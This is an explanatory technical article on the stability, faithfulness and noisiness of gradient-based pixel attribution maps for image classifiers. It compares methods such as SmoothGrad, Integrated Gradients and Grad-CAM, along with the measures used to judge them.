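# Stability and Faithfulness of Pixel Attribution Maps When the Input Image Changes

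## What is a pixel attribution map, and what should it do when the image changes?

A pixel attribution map gives each pixel of an image a numerical score for how much it mattered to a chosen output of an image classifier. Many papers call it a saliency map or a heatmap, because researchers usually display it as a coloured overlay on the picture. Researchers use the maps to check what a classifier relies on. For example, a network may label a photograph "boxer" because of the dog or because of the lawn behind it, and they can't tell which from the label alone. Most methods for making these maps use gradients, which the software that trains a network already computes efficiently.

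People who use attribution maps tend to expect a map to stay nearly the same when a small change to the image leaves the predicted class as it was, and to change when the model predicts a different class. Both expectations need qualification, and some of the qualifications follow from the formulas alone.

### Class scores and their gradients

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $N$ pixel values, and returns one raw score for each of $C$ classes. These raw scores $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

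$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The target class is the one whose score the map explains. The user can choose any class as the target, but most people choose the predicted one.

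The gradient of a class score is the list of its derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, one per pixel value. If the derivative for some pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation computes all $N$ derivatives in a single pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the image.

It matters whether the score in question is the logit or the probability. Differentiating the softmax gives

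$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

so the gradient of a probability compares the target class with a weighted average of all the classes. A pixel that raises every logit equally scores zero, a point that Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, make about the softmax in general. The whole gradient also shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits. They were generating images that maximise a class, and a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define their method for an output between 0 and 1 and show it with softmax scores. Two maps that both carry the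 label "gradient" can therefore measure different things.

### The main methods

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is the starting point for most of the others:

$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A colour pixel has three derivatives, and they kept the one with the largest absolute value. They reasoned that very close to a given image, the network behaves like a linear function of the pixels, with the derivatives as its weights. A high score therefore means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the logit a lot, not that the pixel's presence accounts for the logit. Taking the absolute value also hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the logit. Each map they printed was the average of ten maps, computed from ten cropped and reflected copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad, a later method, averages maps from noisy copies instead.

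Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, derive the same formula by multiplying every pixel by a mask value, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, and differentiating with respect to the mask when every value is 1. In both cases, the score estimates the effect of deleting a pixel by setting it to zero. In the network that Simonyan and colleagues trained on zero-centred images, zero is an average colour rather than black. Multiplying by the input makes maps look sharper, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods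 for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that nobody knows how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

Both methods fail where the network's response has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example with a ReLU, the common network unit that passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and stays flat after $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing that could have caused the rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

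$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer sums the gradient at discrete steps, and the paper reports that between 20 and 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

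Integrated gradients requires a baseline image $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. But each pixel's attribution is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, this includes every black part of a black cat. Sundararajan and colleagues also accept that an image of pure noise would qualify as a baseline, and it would give a different map.

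Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. When a signal $g$ travels back through a ReLU whose input on the forward pass was $a$, ordinary backpropagation lets it through if $a > 0$ and blocks it otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, block it also when $g$ itself is negative. The formula, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives it in slightly different symbols, is

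$$g_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big( \mathbb{1}[a > 0] \cdot g \big)$$

Ordinary backpropagation leaves a signal of −2 unchanged at an active ReLU, while guided backpropagation sets it to 0. The resulting pictures are much cleaner, with crisp outlines of eyes and fur. However, Springenberg and colleagues state that the method does not compute a true gradient, so the argument that derivatives act as local weights does not apply to it.

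Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale and serves in this literature as the method against which researchers compare the pixel-level ones. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer of a network, which holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some feature occurs. They average the gradient of the class logit over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per feature, then add up the grids with those weights and keep the positive part:

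$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

In VGG and AlexNet, two standard networks of the time, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog in the same picture but cannot pick out the stripes on the cat.

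These methods are old by the standards of the field and still in use. Birchfield's 2026 *Introduction to Computer Vision* teaches both the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, place most of the same methods in one framework. Their central claim is that every attribution method makes assumptions, stated or not, about what a missing feature is, what the comparison point is, or which path to integrate along. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Any claim about whether a map changed therefore has to name the method that produced it.

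### How alike are two maps?

It also has to name a measure of similarity. Three are common.

Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps and no scores tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels. It is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Every pixel counts equally, including the thousands in the background whose scores hardly differ.

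Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common, so the background doesn't affect it. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the top 1,000 pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two random maps would share about 20 of those, or 2%. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), which concerns text classifiers, uses the top half of the words in a sentence. An overlap of 0.5, which would be a strong result on the image measure, is therefore no better than chance on the text measure.

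SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from research on image quality. Within a small window it compares the two maps' means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A \mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + c_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the denominator away from zero, and the final SSIM value is the average over all windows. Identical maps score 1. SSIM depends on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order, so the result depends on how the researcher rescaled the maps beforehand.

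The measures can give conflicting results even for maps of only six pixels. Suppose A is the original map, and B and C are maps of two altered images.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Map B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Map C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

B has moved its two high scores to different pixels. C has kept them in place and reversed the order of the unimportant rest.

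| Compared with A | Spearman | Top-2 overlap | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map B | 0.54 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Map C | 0.43 | 1 | 0.86 |

(The SSIM figures use all six pixels as one window and omit the constants.) Map B is closer by rank correlation, but C is much closer by the other two measures, and most people looking at the heatmaps would also choose C.

Smaller choices also change the correlations. A map and its negative correlate at −1 if the researcher keeps the signs and at 1 if the researcher takes absolute values first. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* replaces negative correlations with zero before averaging, so correlations of 0.6 and −0.2 average 0.3 instead of 0.2.

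### Four cases

The two expectations give four possible outcomes when somebody alters an image.

| | Map stays nearly the same | Map changes clearly |
|---|---|---|
| **Same predicted class** | Looks right: the map is stable | Looks wrong: the map is unstable |
| **Different predicted class** | Looks wrong: the map is unresponsive | Looks right: the map is responsive |

Stability means that the map stays nearly the same under a class-preserving change, which is a change to the image that leaves the model's predicted class the same. Responsiveness means that the map changes under a class-changing change, which makes the model predict a different class. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, ask for both. A small perturbation that does not affect the decision should not affect the attributions, and an attack that flips the decision should alter them significantly.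 These requirements matter in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and suggest that retina specialists might use the maps to decide borderline cases. If a little camera noise moved the highlights without changing the grade, a specialist would not know which map to use.

Class specificity is a separate property that is easy to confuse with responsiveness. A method is class-specific if its maps of the same image differ between target classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph containing both animals. Responsiveness involves two different images. If the researcher always maps the predicted class, the target class can change along with the image, and either change may alter the map.

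A map is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model will respond to certain inputs, and define its faithfulness as the accuracy of those predictions. A more common test is to delete the high-scoring pixels and check whether the model's score falls. Ancona and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye, because people favour maps that match their expectations and so penalise methods that may be closer to what the network does.

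A small demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) shows how a faithful map can look absurd. Birchfield trained a network to tell cats from automobiles, using a training set in which every automobile photograph had a 5 by 5 white square in the top-left corner. The network learned to rely on the square, classifying 98% of test images correctly when they had it and 63% when they did not. On images with the square, the plain gradient map peaked inside it 96% of the time, and the Grad-CAM map always did. A viewer who expected the maps to highlight wheels would call them bad, but they correctly show what the network used.

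### Why the table is disputable

The same network gives a reason to doubt the cell marked "unstable". If the square is painted into the corner of a car photograph that the network recognises without any marker, the predicted class is still "automobile", but the prediction now rests on the square. A faithful map should therefore change, and a stable one would be misleading. Over the whole test set, the plain gradient map peaked in the corner on 56% of images without the marker and 96% with it, while Grad-CAM peaked there on 92% and 100%. Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour, because the network depends on that corner whether or not anything is in it. One could equally object that an empty corner cannot be the reason for calling something a car. A language model wrote most of the notes, and the test covers two classes of tiny images, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't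 establish anything about the two methods.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) reports pairs of similar images with the same predicted label but very different maps. It adds that this does not imply that the interpretation methods are broken. The network may process the two images differently and still reach the same label.

A map in the cell marked "unresponsive" may also be faithful, because two classes can rest on the same region. A network that wavers between two breeds of dog probably uses the muzzle for both, so a map that highlights the muzzle before and after the prediction switches may be right both times. If there are only two classes and the maps show the absolute gradient of the softmax probability, the maps for the two classes are identical for any given image. This is because $P_1 + P_2 = 1$, so the gradient of $P_1$ is exactly the negative of the gradient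 of $P_2$, and taking absolute values removes the difference in sign.

The predicted class can also switch abruptly while the logits change smoothly. If a faint change to the image takes two competing logits from 2.01 and 2.00 to 2.00 and 2.01, the label flips even though the scores have barely changed. An attribution map for a fixed target class may not need to change much in this case.

The two cells that look right don't guarantee anything either. A procedure that only traced the outlines in the photograph would be stable under faint noise, and one that returned new random numbers every time would be perfectly responsive.

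### A warning about "sensitivity"

Papers use "sensitivity" in at least three senses, so a claim that a method "is sensitive" is unclear unless the reader knows which one the author means. Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as an axiom that every method should satisfy: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the flat-ReLU example. Other papers use sensitivity to mean how much a map shifts under insignificant changes to the image, in which case less is better. Nielsen and colleagues use both senses in one tutorial, listing sensitivity among the requirements for a method and later stating that a good method exhibits low sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues add a third, Sensitivity-n, which a method satisfies if the scores of any $n$ pixels add up to the change in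 output when those pixels are set to zero.

### The linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of pixels, $S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$. The logit's gradient with respect to the image is $w_c$ for every image. Simonyan and colleagues used this case to motivate gradient maps, since the size of a weight indicates how important its pixel is to the class. Fong and Vedaldi objected that a map that is the same for every image cannot show what is salient in a particular one.

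This uninformative map does exactly what the four cases require. When the predicted class stays the same, the map does not change, so Spearman correlation, top-k overlap and SSIM all equal 1, even between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a sofa that the model mistakes for a cat. When the predicted class changes, the map switches to another weight vector. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 possible gradient maps, and the predicted class alone determines which one appears.

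The map does give the exact effect of nudging each pixel. Ancona and colleagues distinguish this local effect from a global one, how much each feature contributed to the output. In their example, two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, grow to a total of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so an extra dollar returns more in $x_2$. But if somebody has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, the contributions are \$105,000 and \$10,000, so $x_1$ contributed more. These contributions are gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers, as does measuring the change in output when each feature is set to zero in turn.

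Global attribution maps, such as gradient times input, don't have this perfect stability. For example, a linear model might give three pixels weights of (2, −1, 1) for one class, with no bias, while a rival class's logit is always 0. The images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2) then both get a logit of 2 and the same predicted class. The gradient map is (2, −1, 1) for both images. Gradient times input gives (2, 0, 0) for the first and (0, 0, 2) for the second. These maps don't overlap, which is correct because the evidence has moved from the first pixel to the third. A measure of stability alone would still rank the gradient map higher.

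Deep networks are nonlinear, so their gradients vary from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and that the remaining problem can explain why gradient maps of real networks are so diffuse, with strong responses where the photograph shows nothing of obvious interest.

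## Why do gradient maps look noisy?

In the gradient map of a photograph, the higher scores usually fall roughly around the object, but bright specks are scattered over the rest of the image. Backpropagation computes the true derivatives, so the specks are not rounding errors. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) conceded in *SmoothGrad* that nobody could tell in advance whether the specks reflect how the network classifies or have a more superficial cause.

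A map is noisy if its scores vary erratically from pixel to pixel within one image, whereas a derivative fluctuates if its value at one pixel varies erratically as the image changes. A linear classifier whose weights vary erratically from pixel to pixel has a noisy map, but its derivatives don't fluctuate because they are the same for every image. Several explanations of noisiness start from fluctuation, so they need a further argument to explain why a single map is noisy.

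### Sharp changes in the derivative

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. The gradient of a logit is constant within each piece and jumps when a change to the image switches some ReLU on or off. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that ordinary training gives no reason to expect the derivatives to vary smoothly. They added one sample of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image, then followed the straight line from the original image to the noisy one. A person could not tell these two images apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. But the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. The rate at which the gradient changes is the input curvature, which is also relevant to stability. They plotted only one pixel of one image, so the plot doesn't show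 how common this behavior is.

A function of one variable shows how a tiny ripple can take over a gradient:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(500x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(500x)$$

The ripple never changes $f$ by more than 0.01, but the derivative ranges from −4 to 6 because differentiating the ripple multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, here 500. The overall slope is 1, but the derivative at a single point might be far from that.

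### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{M(x + \epsilon_1) + M(x + \epsilon_2) + \dots + M(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Here $M$ is the gradient map, $n$ is the number of copies, and each $\epsilon$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues define the noise level as $\sigma$ divided by the range of the pixel values, and found that 10% to 20% worked best for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. If pixels run from 0 to 255, 10% means a $\sigma$ of about 25. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Bacha and George (2025) still use these settings in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, adding 10% noise and averaging 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because they had no correct maps to compare against.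 On 200 randomly chosen images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, and it helped most when the object stood against a uniform background.

In the ripple example, averaging over Gaussian noise gives

$$1 + 5\, e^{-500^2 \sigma^2 / 2} \cos(500x)$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$ the exponential is about 0.000004, so the ripple disappears and the slope of 1 remains. With $\sigma = 0.001$ it is 0.88, and most of the ripple remains. The ripple cancels only if the researcher averages the signed derivatives. Averaging the squared derivatives at $\sigma = 0.01$ gives 13.5, of which the trend contributes 1. SmoothGrad also can't remove specks that don't fluctuate, so it returns the static-like map of the linear classifier unchanged.

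Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, apply the same reasoning to any classifier by treating its output as a sum of waves along the pixel values. Differentiation is a high-pass filter because it multiplies a wave of frequency $k$ by $k$. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the wave by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so it is a low-pass filter. SmoothGrad does both, which makes it a band-pass filter that peaks at $k = 1/\sigma$, and doubling $\sigma$ halves the frequency that the map emphasises. Their sample maps for a ResNet-50, which average squared gradients, look quite different at different noise levels. They warn that users may be tempted to pick the noise level that produces the map they expected.

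Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, objected that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded it as a Taylor series, which for one variable begins

$$\hat{M} \approx M + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} M'' + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} M'''' + \dots$$

They found the plain gradient and a series of higher derivatives. The smoothing comes from the higher derivatives in their expansion, although they could not identify any term with it. For a ripple of frequency $k$, each additional pair of derivatives contributes a factor of $-k^2$, and the series adds up to $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, the same factor as before. The expansion fits ReLU networks badly, because the higher derivatives of their logits are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist.

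Sarpong and Commey more usefully describe SmoothGrad as a way to estimate, by random sampling, the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies of the image. A SmoothGrad map is therefore an accurate gradient map of the smoothed model rather than the original.

### Does depth scramble the gradient?

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of untrained ReLU networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs, each a single number. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise.

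A path through the network contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Half the units active for the first input are therefore also active for the second, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients after $L$ layers is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, or about 0.3 for ten layers.

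This result applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. The assumption about shared units also suits two unrelated inputs better than two almost identical photographs, which would activate mostly the same units. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, found that in trained networks depth had little effect on the fine-grained content of gradient maps, while skip connections increased it slightly and batch normalisation increased it a lot. Depth alone is therefore a weak explanation for the specks in a trained classifier's maps.

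### Irrelevant features and Rectified Gradient

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the noise to the forward pass. A ReLU lets through any positive signal, so in a photo of a dog on a lawn, it can pass signals from the lawn as well as the dog. The gradient travels back through the same active units and reaches the lawn. Kim and colleagues also observe that irrelevant regions often have small gradients in the upper layers, which grow through repeated multiplication on the way down to the pixels.

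Kim and colleagues tested whether maps can highlight useless features by covering the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch contained no information about the class, and the network's test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps had non-zero scores inside the patch. They concluded that the maps can be untruthful, but this doesn't follow, because a non-zero gradient is correct if altering the patch would alter the logit. When they measured the effect across methods, they used the same patch in every image, so training never penalised the network for being sensitive to changes there.

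Their second experiment is more convincing about relevance. In 100 correctly classified images, they blanked out the network's internal activations either on the object or on the background. Blanking the object reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more than blanking the background did. However, the internal feature maps seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. They made this comparison by eye and left a proper count to future work.

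Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, discards weak signals at every layer of the backward pass. If a unit has activation $a$ and receives gradient $g$ from above, then

$$g_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{1}[a \cdot g > \tau] \cdot g$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the $q$-th percentile of the products $a \cdot g$ in that layer. For example, four units with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000 have products 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the threshold admits only one unit, the second passes its gradient of 10 downwards and the others pass nothing. At the image, the method multiplies the result by the pixel values and keeps the positive part. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives guided backpropagation times input. Raising $q$ from 20 to 80 changed little, because most activations in a ReLU network are zero anyway. Above 95, the map of a cabbage butterfly shrank to the spots on its wing, and most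 of the published comparisons use 98.

A method that deletes 98% of the signals at each layer will produce a clean background whether or not the background mattered, so the pictures are not evidence for the hypothesis. Kim and colleagues also replaced the lowest-scoring pixels of the CIFAR-10 images with a constant, retrained the network, and summarised the lost accuracy in one number, where lower is better. Rectified Gradient scored 0.338, the plain gradient 0.446 and a random choice of pixels 0.444. Some of the advantage probably comes from multiplying by the input, since gradient times input scored 0.418. But the plain gradient did no better than chance at finding pixels that a network could do without. When they replaced the highest-scoring pixels instead, every method scored between 0.538 and 0.557, too close to support much of a conclusion.

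### Grids from pooling and strides

Some of the noise has a regular pattern, like a checkerboard. Convolutional networks shrink their internal grids, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, the cell that held the largest value gets the whole gradient. If a gradient of 4 arrives at a block of four cells, max-pooling passes 4 to that cell and 0 to the others, whereas average pooling would pass 1 to each. Moving a filter by more than one pixel at a time (a stride above 1) can also leave a grid pattern, because some pixels fall under more filter positions than their neighbours.

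Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced the fine-grained variation in the gradient through the layers of a ResNet50 and saw it jump at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the effect, so this part of the noise comes from the network's design and not from what it learned about images. The derivative is still correct, because a very small change to a cell that isn't the largest in its block doesn't affect the output.

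### The spectral account

Mehrpanah and colleagues try to connect the specks in a single map with the sharpness of the function that the network computes. They first need a measure of noisiness. They replace the scores in a map with their ranks, take the Fourier transform across the width and height of the picture, square the magnitudes to get the power at each frequency, and average over directions. The expected frequency is then

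$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega \, S(\omega) \, d\omega$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the power at frequency $\omega$. A map with 90% of its power at 5 cycles per image and 10% at 100 has an expected frequency of 14.5. A blurry map scores low and a speckled one high. Because the measure uses ranks, faint specks in the background count as much as strong ones.

The network has its own spectrum, which describes how abruptly its output changes as pixel values change. Nobody can compute this spectrum for a real network. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue, in an informal theorem, that the high-frequency end of the network's spectrum is proportional to that of the gradient map's spectrum if neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they do in photographs.

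Suppose a patch of sky brightens gradually from left to right and, for simplicity, that the network treats every pixel there alike and its response bends sharply at one particular brightness. Neighbouring pixels on either side of that brightness then get very different derivatives, which creates a sharp edge in the map. The proof replaces the network with a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on training images, an approximation from the theory of very wide networks. It considers only one training image and one point where that image's pixel values cross those of the image being explained. It also assumes that pixel values vary continuously, which rules out edges in the photograph itself. These are strong assumptions, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

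For the experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues smoothed the ReLU by convolving it with a Gaussian of precision $\beta$. In practice they used a close approximation, the SoftPlus function:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x; \beta) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A small $\beta$ replaces the kink with a gentle curve, and as $\beta$ grows the function approaches the ReLU. They trained small convolutional networks that differed only in $\beta$, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To compare networks of similar accuracy, they stopped training when validation accuracy reached 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on both sizes of Imagenette. Over ten random initialisations per dataset, the average expected frequency rose with $\beta$ in all four settings. For a network trained on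 Imagenette, smoothing the activation function roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient map, from 0.390 with ReLU to 0.202 with $\beta = 0.9$ (both multiplied by 10,000).

### The explanation gap

SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and smooths only a stand-in for it. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy the explanation gap. For a model $f$ and a smoothed stand-in $\tilde{f}$, it is the squared difference between their gradients, added up over the data:

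$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \left\| \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \right\|^2 dx$$

Most methods never construct their stand-in explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap as the absolute difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient map. The table gives each method's expected frequency, multiplied by 10,000, with the estimated gap in brackets. The small networks were trained on Imagenette, and the other two are standard ImageNet classifiers.

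| Map | Small network, ReLU | Small network, β = 0.9 | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |

In the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduces the expected frequency by about a quarter and produces a large gap. In the smoothed network, there is almost nothing left for it to remove. On the ResNet50, it reduces the expected frequency by only 6%. Grad-CAM has the largest gap on both ImageNet classifiers, 0.130 on the ResNet50 and 0.041 on the transformer.

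The gap is a poor measure of faithfulness on its own. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even where the network's response has flattened out and the gradient misses a feature that accounts for the output. The estimate also doesn't account for where the scores are. Flipping a map from left to right moves the highlights to the other side of the picture but leaves the map's expected frequency unchanged, so the estimated gap would be zero. And a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two models behave differently. In the ripple example, replacing $f$ with the straight line $x$ gives an average squared difference in slope of 12.5, but the outputs never differ by more than 0.01.

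### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses the same weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then mix information between patches. The gradient passes back through the same weights for every patch, so similar patterns can repeat across the map. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) attribute the grid patterns in transformer maps to this patch step and attention. They find that the patterns are fairly constant across images, which limits their use for explaining any particular prediction.

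Wróbel and colleagues also identify a source of noise that ReLU layers lack. They write a transformer layer as an operation $L(X)$ that depends on its input $X$ and also acts on it. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big) X$$

The first part is what the layer does to this input, and the second is how that operation would change if the input changed. The second can vary sharply even when the first is nearly constant. For example, if $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(500x)$ and $x$ is close to 1, the first part stays between 0.99 and 1.01 while the second ranges from about −5 to 5. For a ReLU, the second part is zero except at the kink, because the unit is either on or off.

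Their method, DAVE, drops the second part and averages the first over small rotations and added noise. They scored each method by how often the highest attribution fell on the labelled object. On a standard ViT-B/16, gradient times input succeeded 32.7% of the time, SmoothGrad 34.3% and DAVE 60.2%. On DeiT-B, another transformer, the figures were 30.3%, 30.2% and 63.5%. By this measure, averaging over noise alone helps these models very little, although landing on the object doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

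The theory about ReLU does not carry over well to transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one ViT-B/16 on Imagenette with ReLU and another with GELU, a smoother activation function. The theory predicts noisier maps for ReLU, but the plain gradient's expected frequency was slightly lower with ReLU (0.239) than with GELU (0.248). They suggest that the theory assumes the wrong kind of similarity function for transformers.

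### How much of the noise is an artefact?

The derivatives really do vary this sharply, so none of the noise is an artefact if the map is meant to show the effect of an infinitesimal change to each pixel. But the sharp variation seems to have little influence on the output when the image changes by a noticeable amount. If the map is meant to show which parts of the image the decision depends on, much of the noise is therefore probably an artefact, at least in convolutional networks. No study has quantified how much.

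There is good evidence that the noise is a property of the model. Smoothing the ReLU halved it in a network of similar accuracy, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ResNet50 has noisy maps after ordinary training and sparse ones after training on images altered to fool it. It is less clear that the model needs the fine detail. When Mehrpanah and colleagues continued training past the accuracy limit, the smoother networks were less accurate, which they attribute to a reduced ability to learn high-frequency information. But they also note that ReLU networks have better-established initialisation schemes and converge better, so the smoother networks may have trained less well.

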